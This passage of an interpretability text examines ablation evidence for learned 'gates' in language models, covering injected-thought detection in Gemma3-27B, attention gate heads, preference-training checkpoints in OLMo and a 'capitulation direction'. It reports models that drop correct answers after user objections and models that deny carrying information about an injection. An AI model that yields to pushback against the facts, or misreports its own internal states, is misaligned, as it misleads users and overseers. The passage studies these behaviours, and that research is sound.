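*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a much larger network and an odder behaviour. When researchers add a concept's vector to a language model's internal state, the model sometimes replies that it detects an "injected thought".

Most of the experiments use Gemma3-27B, which has 27 billion weights and 62 layers. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers took the model's internal state at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. They added four times this difference to the model's state at layer 37. They told the model that half the trials would contain an injected thought and asked whether it detected one. A second language model judged the replies.

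Gemma reported an injected thought in 38.2% of the trials with an injection and in none of those without one. The rate varied widely between concepts. The model reported 55 of them at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 others.

To find where this happens, the researchers replaced the output of one feed-forward layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing layer 45's output had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. They then examined the layers with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce a layer's output as a sum of many features, each with its own activation and output direction.

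They scored each feature by how strongly it pushed the answer towards "Yes" over "No". The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "No" became the candidate gates. Many of them were most active without an injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger in either direction. The top candidate, in layer 45, is normally active just before an emphatic "no" in ordinary text. The proposed gates thus suppress a "Yes", and an injection makes them less active.

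Other features must turn the gates down, so the researchers looked for features that became more active with stronger injections, correlated with detection and with naming the concept, and had an output direction that opposed the top gates. They found hundreds of thousands, which they call evidence carriers. Some relate to one subject, such as geological terms for the concept "granite", while others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

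These experiments use "ablating" in an unusual sense, to mean resetting a feature to the value it has without an injection. This turns a gate feature back up and an evidence carrier back down. The researchers also did the reverse, copying values from injected runs into runs without an injection. The table gives detection rates for 100 concepts, with ten trials per concept.

| Features changed | Injected runs, before | Injected runs, features reset | Runs without injection, values copied in |
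|---|---|---|---|
| Gate features (under 200) | 39.5% | 10.1% | up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers (441,000) | 38.6% | 13.8% | about 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most promote "Yes" | – | no meaningful change | near zero |

Resetting the gate features removed 74% of the reports, and resetting the evidence carriers removed 64%. These percentages can't be added together because the carriers are supposed to act through the gates. The remaining reports could come from gates outside the top 200, from calculations that the transcoders miss, or from a different route.

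The control in the last row of the table shows that the gate features' direct effect on the answer isn't enough to explain the result. The researchers chose these features because they promote "No", so turning them back up is expected to produce more "No" answers. But the features at the other end of the same ranking had no such effect.

A second control tested the link between carriers and gates. Resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activation for six example concepts, while resetting the carriers expected to affect it least made almost no difference. This held even for the concept "monuments", which the model never reported.

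Neither control shows that the gates are specific to injected thoughts. Features that activate before "no" in ordinary text might turn a "Yes" into a "No" on any question. Turning these features up while the model answers ordinary questions whose answer is "Yes" would help test this.

### Is "gate" the right word?

The researchers provide the first two pieces of evidence, but the third is mixed. In one test, they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, then let it name the concept. It named the concept correctly 57.7% of the time normally and 46.2% of the time with the gate features reset, so most of the information about the concept remained when the reports stopped. However, the researchers also found that naming a concept and detecting an injection rely on largely different mechanisms, so the remaining information may not be the signal that the gates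 control.

The runs without an injection are a bigger problem for the label. Opening a gate when there is no signal behind it should let nothing through. Yet copying in the gate features' values made the model falsely report an injected thought in up to a quarter of these runs. This result is more like the second toy network, where the unit itself supplies the answer. "A default 'No' that an injection removes" may be a better description, and the paper uses similar words.

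Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, come closer to the third piece of evidence. They object that a transcoder is only an approximation, so they study the model's own attention heads. They inject a concept at one of ten marked positions, and the model must give that position's label or answer "none". Three models identified the right position in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

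They trained a mask to select 32 heads, which they call gate heads. Swapping these heads' outputs between runs with and without an injection changed whether the model named a position. One or two heads in a later layer, the router heads, help select which position it names. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the position from the router heads' run. The first toy network behaves the same way. Resetting the gate heads' outputs to their values from a run without an injection suppressed the answers, even when the router heads still supplied a position.

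This is good evidence that "whether" and "where" are partly separate. But the mask was trained to find heads with this effect. The heads that turn reports on were also chosen separately from the heads that turn them off, and nobody has shown a single gate that does both.

The two studies also seem to disagree about attention. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing one attention layer at a time had little effect, while Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads across several layers at once. Redundancy, self-repair, or differences in the tasks and models could explain the apparent disagreement.

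### A real effect on a report that may be wrong

Even a perfect gate ablation would show only what controls the report. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that when every trial is either normal or injected, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt alone pushes the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. So the gate features might control a report that something is unusual, with the model then wrongly describing the unusual state as an injected thought.

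Zou and colleagues regard this as compatible with introspection. By their criteria, detecting an internally caused change is enough, provided the report depends on that change and isn't a direct translation of it into an answer. They disagree with Singh and colleagues partly over what "introspection" should mean, which ablation can't settle.

The number of reports can also change for reasons that have little to do with these gates, because a model can evidently carry information about an injection and still deny having it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, at a lower injection strength, removing a direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from 0 to 7.3%. The top gate kept its usual pattern.

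### Before and after instruction training

Gemma's base model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant, reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. The top gate also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, which suggests that later training developed the gate.

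In that comparison, the researchers used transcoders trained on the instruction-tuned model for both versions, so the features may simply describe the base model less well. But ablating whole layers doesn't depend on transcoders, and no layer stood out in the base model when they did that either.

OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints (saved copies of a network from different stages of training), so researchers can narrow down when the behaviour appears. The table gives the detection rate minus the false-report rate. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to favour one over the other. The last three rows show results for the first row's checkpoint after the researchers fine-tuned it themselves on 5,000 such pairs.

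| Model | Detection minus false reports (points) |
|---|---|
| Official checkpoint after imitating good replies | −11.5 |
| Official checkpoint after DPO | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | +14.4 |
| Fine-tuned with DPO, preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuned to imitate the preferred replies | −13.5 |

The contrast between better and worse replies seems to matter, but removing it and retraining ablates an ingredient of training, not the gate. The researchers found the gate features in Gemma, where their own DPO training raised the base model from −2.7 to +4.6 points at best, far below the official model's +38.2. It is a reasonable guess that preference training creates the gates, but the claim still needs a direct test.

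### When there is no gate to leave out

Researchers can delete a designed gate from the architecture and retrain the network without it. They can't do this with an emergent gate because it isn't a separate part of the architecture, and the same training may produce it again. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, replicated their key findings in LSTMs with other seeds. The same function may also appear in different units after retraining, so removing unit 1150 from the design would only make the layer one unit smaller. There is therefore no obvious way to measure the $L_{00}$ defined earlier.

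Comparing checkpoints is the easiest substitute. If a behaviour and its supposed gate appear at the same point in training, the gate may be responsible, but so may anything else that changed between the checkpoints. Moving one component from one checkpoint to another is more informative. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this with Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. An attention head's output is $SV$, where $S$ contains its attention shares and $V$ the values it gathers. The method runs a checkpoint from before a capability emerged, with one head's $S$ replaced by the shares from a later checkpoint on the same text.

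If this raises the probability of the right word, the values were already useful and the head only needed to attend to the right places. This repeats the third piece of evidence, but across training. Many of the top-ranked heads turned out to have become attention sinks, so the paper discards any head whose attention to the first token rose for every query.

The other option is to suppress the feature throughout training, for instance by holding the activation along its direction constant, and see whether the behaviour still develops. If it does, the network may have built the same gate in another direction. If it doesn't, the feature still may not be the gate, because suppressing almost any other feature might have had the same effect. Enkhbayar's fine-tuning with four clamped features, described earlier, can't rule this out because it had no comparison run with other features clamped.

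### Ablating a candidate that failed

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, made a comparison of this kind in trained networks. They studied cases where a model answers a factual question correctly but sometimes switches to a wrong answer after a user objects. They looked for a direction in the model's internal state that separates these switches from cases where the model kept its answer to the same question.

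Before ablating the direction, they set a validation test for it. To pass, it had to score at least 0.70 on questions not used to fit it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. (They call this threshold a "gate", but it is unrelated to learned gates.) They then removed the direction at every layer in three models, including one where it had failed the test.

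| Model | Validation score | Wrong switches before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632, failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710, passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778, passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

The failed direction is a negative control. If removing it had clearly reduced the switches, the operation itself would probably be disturbing the model, and the result in Qwen2.5-7B would mean little. The interval for the change includes −4.8, so the data can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, and Aamir and Bin Adil's conclusion that removing the direction had no effect is too strong. The two changes differ by 2.7 points, only about one standard error.

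The control is also in a different model, which might react differently to the removal of any direction. Llama-3.1-8B gives a firmer null result, since its interval excludes −4.8. It shows that a direction can pass the test and still have no such effect when removed. A closer control would ablate directions that failed the test in Qwen2.5-7B. The validation test already fits directions to shuffled labels in that model, so removing a few dozen of them would show how much of the 4.8-point drop comes from removing any direction at all.
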